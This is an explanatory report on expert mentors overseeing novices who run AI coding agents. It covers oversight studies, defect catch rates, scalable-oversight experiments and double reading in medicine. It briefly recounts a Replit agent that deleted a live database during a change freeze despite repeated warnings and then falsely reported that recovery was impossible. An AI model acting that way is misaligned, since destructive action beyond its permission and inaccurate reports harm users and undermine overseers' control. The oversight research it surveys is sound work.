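# Expert mentors as overseers when novices operate capable AI agents

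## What does it mean for an expert to oversee a novice who runs an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools and changing files or other systems itself. People can give an agent work they couldn't do themselves, as long as they can describe it. Many organisations now let inexperienced people do this and rely on a more experienced colleague to catch what goes wrong. The novice has little skill in the domain of the work, even if they are skilled with AI tools. The mentor is an experienced practitioner who supervises the novice's use of the agent and can correct or stop it.

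Research on experts overseeing novices who run AI agents is scarce. Most of the evidence concerns either one person using one agent or supervisors and trainees working without an agent, and some of it applies better to this arrangement than the rest.

A much-reported example, whose facts are disputed, comes from Amazon. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that the company's retail arm had called engineers together after a run of outages, one of which kept customers from completing purchases for nearly six hours. According to the newspaper, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed sign-off (required approval before work takes effect) from more senior engineers for any AI-assisted changes. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, reproduced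 more of the newspaper's account, in which the note listed as a contributing factor new uses of generative AI that still lacked settled safeguards.

In a public post, Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The company wrote that only one of the incidents under discussion had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon blamed its own systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have. A spokesperson also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, as Rogelberg reported in *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026).

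*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the meeting document, and that someone had deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting. It also relayed CNBC's report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* said this covered roughly 335 systems. So Amazon may have slowed down risky changes without adopting a rule about who approves a junior's work. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as fact, but the record shows only that a newspaper reported a senior manager had announced one and that Amazon says it does not exist.

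### The chain from agent to mentor

Whatever Amazon did, under the reported rule an agent does the work, a novice directs the agent, and a mentor checks. Each has access to different things.

The agent has the task description, the files it can open and the results of any tests it runs. It has no access to requirements that nobody wrote down, and it is poor at anticipating them. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested eleven models on real changes from 35 open-source projects. On average, the agents completed the stated task 60.7% of the time. Only 14.8% of the time did they also prevent defects that the task description didn't mention and the projects' maintainers later found and fixed. The count excludes defects that the maintainers never found.

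Agents are also bad at noticing their earlier errors. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents extend the same feature over several stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents stopped when their own tests passed, but passing those tests was weak evidence that the code would pass the hidden ones. When agents did notice the earlier error, they repaired it in 34 of 50 stages. This is a fairly good argument for having a person review the agent's work, because much of the difficulty seems to lie in noticing the error, and an agent may well be able to repair it once someone points it out.

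The novice knows what they asked for and has usually seen the agent's summary and the test results. They can question the agent, try the output, ask for another attempt, accept the work or take it to the mentor. But they often cannot tell whether the content is right, and nothing forces them to look. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve students and working professionals who regularly use generative AI. One described asking an agent to implement something, checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. Another pointed out that a long exchange with an agent can be just as thoughtless as a short one if the person's side consists of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever did not work.

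The mentor knows the field, and often the history of the system, and has the authority to correct or stop the work. But mentors tend to get involved late and see only what the novice brings them, which may be a finished change and a summary that the agent wrote. In that case, they have seen less of how the work was done than the novice has, even though they are better able to judge it.

In the one incident that Amazon acknowledges, a senior engineer's approval would have prevented the mistake only if the engineer knew that the wiki was out of date or thought to ask where the advice came from.

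### Silent defects and visible failures

How much the mentor adds depends heavily on the kind of error. Visible failures produce a sign such as a failed test or a crash, while silent defects pass the available checks and give no outward sign.

Dissanayake and colleagues built an experiment around this difference. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the checks, with a comment that exposed the problem, and in the last two it was wrong but passed. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality, so a careful participant had reason to look further. One task, for example, asked for a running total of a member's charges, with approved, refunded and cancelled amounts kept apart. Code that mishandled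 refunds would pass any check that contained no refunds.

Whether a defect is silent depends on the checks, not on how much harm it can do. Adding a test that includes a refund would turn the silent defect into a visible failure. An experienced reader may also quickly spot a problem that no test covers, and this is the main thing a mentor has to offer. Some silent defects are serious: *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined code repairs by agents that passed their tests but still contained security weaknesses. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Their most common concern, named by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that get through review.

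People often miss silent defects, and usually feel confident when they do. Skill in the domain helps. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who rated their own Python more highly fixed more of the silent defects. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, and participants who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI were no better at catching the agent's errors than those who rarely did.

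This is limited evidence, because the sample had six self-described beginners and seven advanced programmers, the correlation was modest (0.34), and nobody in the study had a mentor. Still, it bears on whom an organisation should choose as a mentor. An organisation may be tempted to choose the colleague who is most fluent with agents, but if that colleague does not know the domain, both the mentor and the novice will lack domain expertise.

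### Where the mentor can stand

Mentors can take up four positions:

- Working alongside: the mentor follows the agent's work together with the novice, as it happens.
- Approving before action: nothing takes effect until the mentor has given sign-off.
- Reviewing afterwards: the work takes effect, and the mentor inspects all or some of it later.
- On call: the mentor looks when the novice asks.

The rule that the Financial Times reported requires approval before action. So does a measure that Amazon does acknowledge. After an earlier incident in its cloud division involving its coding agent Kiro, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The reviewer may not be more experienced than the person seeking access.

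The positions differ in how much they rely on the novice. A mentor on call depends on the novice to notice that something is wrong. This may work well enough for visible failures, but a silent defect gives the novice no reason to call. Reviewing afterwards removes that dependence, but the harm may come before the review, so it suits reversible work. A mentor who works alongside the novice sees the most but also spends the most time.

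Experienced people do not want to supervise their own agents constantly either. Eleven of the 21 respondents in the *Hedwig* survey preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. However, they were describing how they would like to oversee an agent themselves, and they could be fairly sure of recognising a milestone, while a novice may not know which steps are risky.

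### What agents can do at the end of 2026

All of this matters more now that agents do larger jobs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes successfully half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

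METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time barely changed. The horizons, however, could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human completion times are wrong by as much as people differ from one another. Applied to the 27-hour figure, that factor gives a range from about 12 hours, which is still more than a working day, to about 62.

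For a mentor, "half the time" is the important part of the definition. An agent fails about as often as it succeeds on tasks near its horizon, and a task's length is a poor guide to whether the agent will complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On tasks near its horizon, the agent succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A rule such as "novices may use agents for anything under two hours" would have allowed plenty of tasks that the agent never got right.

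Results on companies' own work are also uneven. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Judgement remains a weak point. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and its staff found none of them good enough, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Errors in this kind of work tend to go unnoticed because there is no test to reveal them.

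A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the agent's running time. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent that is five times faster would do two hours of skilled work in 24 minutes. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* described researchers who often run several sessions at once, and a novice can do the same. Three sessions at that speed would produce fifteen hours of skilled work in an hour.

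When a novice runs an AI agent, the expert mentor has more work to check and fewer hints about where to read closely. In ordinary supervision, a trainee who needs a day to write something produces only a day's work to check, and during that day the supervisor hears questions and sees false starts that show where the trainee is struggling. A beginner's poor work also tends to look poor. An agent's work arrives quickly and looks finished whether or not it is right. How much time the mentor has for each novice's work then depends on how many novices they supervise.

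### Two aims

Organisations usually want this arrangement to keep the work safe now and to make the novice a competent practitioner later, but even a good mentor may not achieve both.

Teaching the novice sometimes makes oversight easier, because a novice who learns the domain becomes a better first check on the agent. But teaching and oversight both take the mentor's time, and they call for different responses when the mentor finds an error. The quickest safe response is to fix the error or tell the novice exactly what to ask the agent for, but then the novice gets a correct result without any practice. If the mentor instead says that something is wrong and leaves the novice to find it, the novice may learn a good deal, but the work is delayed and a second error may slip past while everyone is looking for the first.

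The agent makes the conflict worse because it does the routine work on which beginners used to train. Long before coding agents, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how people who supervise a machine doing routine work lose the experience they would need to step in, a problem she called the "ironies of automation". Dissanayake and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, add that people who repeatedly accept output without evaluating it learn less and are less prepared to catch subtle errors. One of their interviewees felt that their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI.

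Mentors can lose understanding too. Twelve of the 21 experienced users in the *Hedwig* survey worried about losing their understanding of the code they were responsible for. An organisation that judges the arrangement by its incident count will not notice this loss in either the mentor or the novice. A quarter with few incidents could mean that the novice can now catch the agent's mistakes alone, or that the novice has left the mentor to catch them all.

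## How well can a novice check an agent's work alone?

A beginner checking alone will probably miss most of an agent's silent defects. The best direct evidence is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which 36 participants each faced two silent defects. One participant did nothing on their last task, which leaves 71 attempts. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of them, a catch rate (the share of errors reaching a checker that the checker finds and gets fixed) of 39%.

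Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The order is unsurprising, but the percentages are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The beginners resolved two of about a dozen silent defects, and resolving one more would have raised their figure to 25%. Some participants may also be in the wrong group, because they rated their own skill.

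The study's beginners could already read and write simple scripts, which many people who now run coding agents can't do. The experiment didn't test people without that skill, though it would be surprising if they did better.

The choice of defect affected the catch rate at least as much as skill did. Nine of twelve people caught the defect in the billing task, where the code ignored refunds. Only one of twelve caught the defect in a task about merging overlapping classes in the same room, where the code also merged back-to-back classes. The 39% average would have been different with other planted defects, so it is not a general catch rate for people working alone.

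### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than the required check of the code, such as running an example or questioning the agent. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| How far the participant got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
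| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

A generic check means rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to check its code without telling it what to look for. Such a check would probably have missed the defect in the billing task. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible, but it would also have missed the defect, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the total wasn't zero. That takes very little programming, but the participant has to think of testing refunds first.

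In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never tested a specific risk. Some left this testing to the agent. One mostly copied the instructions and asked the agent to handle edge cases, and another had it generate the tests. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover. Otherwise, the agent that overlooked a requirement also chooses which requirements to test.

The five cases of misread evidence are a different problem, because the participant had already produced the output that showed the error. Other research suggests that people find it hard to recognise wrong output. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions (statements about how code should behave). The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, and were about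 equally confident in both. Plain-language explanations did not help overall, so a novice who asks the agent to explain itself may be no better able to judge its answer.

Novices may also understand little of the code they hand in. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small browser game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets. The agent's users built the game more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code, even though they could review every edit and read a summary of the agent's work. Among the agent's users, weaker programmers submitted code as accurate as stronger programmers' but understood it less. A mentor who sees only the finished work therefore can't tell from its quality whether the novice understood it.

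In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the catch rate rose from 27.8% in the first round of three tasks to 51.4% in the second, after participants saw how their first solutions had actually fared. More of their checks addressed a specific risk, and they were better at recognising what the results meant, but they didn't check more often. Practice and a new suspicion of trick questions could both have contributed. In ordinary work, though, novices don't get regular feedback on the silent defects they miss.

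### Confidence, time and the effect of a warning

Novices' confidence is a poor guide to when they should ask for help. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they caught it, and seeing their first-round results did not make their confidence more accurate. These results count against any arrangement in which the mentor waits for the novice to call, because it is safe only if novices know when they need help.

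The time participants spent on a task was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't show that making novices spend twice as long would help, since a person who finds a defect also has to spend time fixing it. But participants also went without typing for a larger share of the time when they resolved the defect (62.2%) than when they missed it (42.5%), and they may have been reading or thinking during those pauses.

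Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked better indicated whether they had caught a defect than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, because a participant who generally claimed to be thorough was not necessarily more thorough than one who didn't.

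Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came right after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers treat this result as suggestive, because the 11 attempts came from only six people and the overall catch rate was almost the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). If the effect holds up, it is a problem for people who use good agents, because most silent defects they meet will follow a run of correct work.

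The laboratory may also have made people look worse at checking than they are. The tasks were short and nothing depended on them, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. On the other hand, participants had more reason to be suspicious than people whose agent is usually right, because the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of every six tasks and the researchers had warned everyone that the checks were incomplete.

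### Experienced users supervise differently

Using agents a lot may not be enough to make novices good supervisors, although usage data from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, can seem to suggest that it is. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

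Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced users supervise better, because the data don't include how many errors users caught or missed.

The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and some of the rise may come from people changing that setting as they get to know the product. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

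"Experience" here also means sessions with the product rather than knowledge of the domain. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, only domain skill was associated with catching silent defects.

A larger study of Claude Code, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), supports the same conclusion. A model read about 400,000 sessions and rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce. Sessions by apparent novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices were also much more likely to give up.

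This is good evidence that domain knowledge helps people get work done with an agent, and most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. It is weaker evidence that domain knowledge helps them check the agent's work. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user, so the rating partly measured the behaviour it should predict. A session could also count as a verified success because its tests passed, but tests also pass when the work has a silent defect.

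Studies of working programmers also find that experienced people work differently with agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) drew on 13 observations and a survey of 99 developers. It found that the developers planned the agent's work, actively supervised the agent and gave it only a few tasks at a time. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 agent-made changes that open-source projects had accepted. Peripheral contributors tended to merge changes even when verification was incomplete, while core developers were more involved in review. However, a peripheral contributor to one project may be a very good programmer elsewhere.

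Neither study measured how many errors people caught, but a habit of looking closely probably matters. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real coding sessions and found that agents rarely signalled uncertainty and that users typically found errors only when they actively inspected the output.

### Can questioning the model make up for missing knowledge?

Some of the most hopeful evidence comes from AI safety research on how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment called "sandwiching", which tests what non-experts can do without expert help. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, and experts judge the result only at the end.

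Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story. The researchers scored the answers against existing answer keys instead of bringing in experts.

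| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did much better than either people or the model alone. Participants reported that it helped to ask the model for individual facts before asking for an answer. They said it also helped to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation, which could expose inconsistencies.

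But this experiment was small, and its conditions favored the participants. The results for each task come from four people, because the researchers removed a fifth participant who had done far better than the others without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Even then, they were overconfident. When their pooled answer to an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

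Later work was less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose questions that most participants would be unable to answer from their own knowledge, and told participants about the strategies that had seemed to work in 2022. People using the model were right 71% of the time, which was much better than their own first guesses but worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave. They caught some of its errors but also rejected some of its correct answers.

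Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data. On the exam questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that part of the original gain came from participants answering for themselves when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. A novice seldom knows the answer, so would mostly be trusting the model, which isn't oversight. In a second study, participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. That may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.

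Questioning the model sometimes helped, however. Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 conversations in which the participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model simply gave the correct answer during the conversation. But in 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, worked out the right answer by probing, or both. Showing people arguments for both answers also helped when the model was wrong, although it did not improve their overall accuracy.

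All these participants answered questions with older chat models, so the figures don't carry over to agents that change files over many steps. The reanalysis matters more for novices, because it suggests that part of the effect the 2022 results seemed to credit to questioning came from what people already knew. Novices do know what they want, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwiching design to software on this basis. A non-expert guides a model that writes a requirements document, and the measure of success is how well the document reflects what the user intended.

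### What a non-expert can see

A person who knows what they want can try the result and see whether it does what they wanted. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines how much a person can check this way. It follows a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. She couldn't realistically review the code, so she tried each change in a private copy of the system and decided herself what went live. The agents had no access to real patient data.

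This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended. She also found a way to test the tests. After someone found a fault, the workflow recreated it to confirm that the new test would fail. This gives a non-expert evidence about whether a test works without having to read it, but only for faults that someone has already found. Her checks eventually covered 69 of 84 items drawn from external security and privacy standards, although nobody had consulted those standards when creating the checks.

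It worked badly for things she could see only through other software. Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another monitor classified legitimate long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the system. Ferris and Bonilla report a single case and do not claim that the platform was secure or that the method would work for others. Still, the case shows that a careful non-expert can do a lot, and that their checks are weakest where they need a mentor's knowledge of what a working backup or a complete audit looks like.

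In a similar but better-known case in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was using the agent to build an application without a developer. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies, and the agent deleted it during a freeze on changes, despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and told Fortune (2025) that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's claim.

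The deletion was a visible failure, but it was possible only because the agent's development work and the live application used the same database. The SaaStr team had never imagined that they would, and nothing on the screen showed it. An experienced developer would probably have asked about this before letting the agent start. Replit later separated the two databases by default.

Lemkin kept using agents after the failed project, and SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* describes five applications that the team later put into use. It advises others to allow about a month for each application and to spend 60% of that time on testing. Lemkin recalled being unable to work out why things broke in the failed project, or to trust that they worked when they seemed to. The guide warns that agents cut corners on security in ways that people without security knowledge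 won't notice, and it advises anyone putting such an application into production to have a strong developer with security experience review everything.

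## How many of the novice's missed errors does an expert catch?

The developer whom SaaStr's guide recommends would review work that someone else had already checked, even if only lightly, so what matters is how many of the first person's missed errors the developer catches. No published experiment appears to have had a novice operate an agent and a mentor review the work, then counted the errors that both people missed. Research on human oversight of AI is thin in general. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most of it as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Any estimate therefore has to combine the catch rates of people working alone with results from medicine, where second readers are common.

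### The arithmetic of two checks

A silent defect escapes if the novice misses it and the mentor then misses it too. The escape rate, which is the share of errors still present after every check, is therefore:

escape rate = novice's miss rate × mentor's miss rate on what the novice missed

It is tempting to fill in the second factor with the mentor's ordinary miss rate. That is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that a defect the novice missed is no more likely than any other to get past the mentor. Write N for a miss by the novice and M for a miss by the mentor. Then, in general:

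P(N and M) = P(N) × P(M) + Cov(N, M)

The covariance, Cov(N, M), is the actual rate at which both people miss a defect minus the product of their individual miss rates. It is positive when the two tend to miss the same defects, and negative when the mentor is especially good at finding the ones the novice misses.

Suppose there are 100 silent defects, and that novices and mentors catch them at the rates found for beginners (16.7%) and advanced programmers (57.1%) in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Matching the groups this way is an assumption, because the programmers in the experiment were each checking their own agent's work.

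| Arrangement | Novice catches | Mentor catches | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 17 | – | 83 |
| Mentor alone | – | 57 | 43 |
| Both, and the mentor catches 57.1% of what the novice missed | 17 | 48 | 36 |
| Both, and the mentor catches 40% of what the novice missed | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The mentor provides nearly all the safety. Even if the novice and mentor miss defects independently, adding the novice's check to the mentor's removes only about seven more defects. In the last row, adding the novice's check makes the result worse, leaving 50 defects instead of the 43 the mentor alone would have left. With these figures, the mentor has to catch at least 48.5% of what the novice missed for the pair to do as well as the mentor alone. That threshold falls to about 30% if the novice catches 39.1% of defects, as the intermediate programmers did.

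For 50 defects to escape, as in the last row, the mentor must check worse than they would alone. A mentor who checks as well as they would alone misses 43, so even if the novice misses all of those too, only 43 escape. The mentor might check worse because they put in less effort when somebody else has already looked, or because something the novice hands over misleads them.

### What second readers find in practice

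Hospitals sometimes have an expert reread every scan that a junior doctor has read, so we can estimate how many of the junior's misses the expert catches. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. The first reader was typically a radiology resident, and a board-certified radiologist read the scan again within a few days. The scans contained 176 confirmed brain bleeds. First readers missed 24 of them, and second readers caught 16 of those.

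The second readers caught 95.5% of all the bleeds, but only 67% of those the residents had missed on the first reading. Multiplying the two groups' overall miss rates predicts that about one bleed would escape both readers, but eight did. Part of this gap may arise because the second readers caught all 152 bleeds that the residents had caught. If they had the residents' reports in front of them, they would have known where to look, and their 95.5% would partly reflect the residents' work. The 67% may also be too high, because the researchers closely re-examined only scans that a radiologist or one of three AI systems had flagged, so bleeds that everyone missed aren't counted.

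Second readers did worse in a breast-screening experiment, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). Four radiologists read mammograms that already carried marks from a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI system. In 52 readings the first reader had missed a cancer, and the second reader found it in 20 (38%). This is close to the 40% in the last row of the table. However, the second readers were not generally senior to the first, so the figure reflects the difficulty of finding what another reader has missed more than the benefit of seniority.

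The second readers were better at rejecting false alarms, dismissing 193 of 394, or about half. Readers can examine and reject the mark that a false alarm puts on the image, but no mark points them to a missed cancer. Silent defects in an agent's work are more like the missed cancers.

In the same experiment, the second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked. They found 20 that the first reader had missed, so the share of cancers detected rose only from 85.9% to 87.8%. A mentor can undo a novice's correct work in the same way, for example by telling them to remove a safeguard that looks unnecessary. The two-checker formula leaves out these reversals because it assumes that an error stays caught once the first person has caught it. A fuller calculation would add them to the escape rate.

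### Why both people miss the same error

A shared blind spot is a cause that makes novice and mentor miss the same error. For example, some errors are hard for everyone to catch. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) traces this point to software engineering in the 1980s, where engineers had assumed that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 separately written versions of one program through a million tests each and found that they failed together far more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained why: if some inputs are harder than others, even programs with nothing in common will tend to fail on the same ones.

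The effect could be large for people too. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed the billing defect 25% of the time and the class-merging defect 92% of the time. Suppose half of all defects were as easy as the billing one and half as hard as the class-merging one, and two equally skilled people checked for them without conferring. Each would miss 58% on average, and multiplying their miss rates suggests that 34% of defects would escape both. The actual figure would be 45%, because most defects the first person misses are hard ones, which the second person usually misses too. A mentor reduces this overlap only if the defects that are hard for the novice are easier for the mentor. The best mentor for a particular novice may therefore not be the person with the highest overall catch rate.

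A mentor can also miss the same errors as the novice if both read only the agent's summary, because neither has checked the work itself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested how well people could find errors from an agent's account of its work. Participants missed small but important errors when the screen listed the agent's steps with summaries in between. A redesigned screen, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

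Sources can mislead experts in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions, look at an AI system's answer with its citations, and then answer again. The system raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one citation supported the AI. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none did.

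These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been the more confusing ones. Still, this kind of error can get past a conscientious mentor who checks the evidence, because the agent chose that evidence. For example, opening the outdated wiki page in Amazon's incident would only have confirmed the bad advice.

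When tests pass, a mentor who looks only at the same results as the novice learns nothing new about silent defects. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they didn't go through much of what the agent was doing unless it wasn't working. A mentor with that habit would catch visible failures, which the novice could probably have caught anyway, but almost no silent defects.

The novice's framing can also misdirect the mentor. A novice who asks "is the cancellation logic right?" draws attention to the cancellation logic, when the defect may be in the refunds. Framing can bias the agent too when the novice asks it for a second opinion. Amoei and colleagues describe a medical trial in which a language model gave its diagnoses either before or after seeing the clinician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's diagnoses included all of the clinician's 48% of the time when it answered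 second and 3% of the time when it answered first. So when a novice tells the mentor that "the agent agrees with me", the agent may just be repeating the novice's opinion.

Experts may also miss some errors because of how the agent was trained. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if people misjudge some kind of research task, and developers train an agent on those judgements, the agent will make errors that human reviewers are unlikely to catch. The paper makes this argument about AI-generated research and does not measure the effect. If the argument is right, a more senior mentor would help only as far as their judgement differs from the judgements used in training.

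An organisation would find it hard to measure how often its novices and mentors miss the same errors. Amoei and colleagues work through an invented audit of 1,000 medical cases in which the clinician is wrong in 9.5%, the model in 7.5% and both in 1.5%, about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent. They propose rejecting a pair whose joint error rate exceeds 1.2 times the independent figure. But at these error rates, a pair whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits of 20,000. A software team that looks back over a few hundred reviewed changes will not learn much about this overlap. Planting known defects would be more efficient, since every case would then contain something to miss.

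### Does expertise protect against a wrong AI?

Experts resist wrong AI output better than beginners do across several kinds of medical image. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers saw false AI alarms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

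But experience doesn't always protect this well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The very experienced readers were still more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they got most of these cases wrong.

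Training in AI may not solve the problem either. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. This group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, after adjustment.

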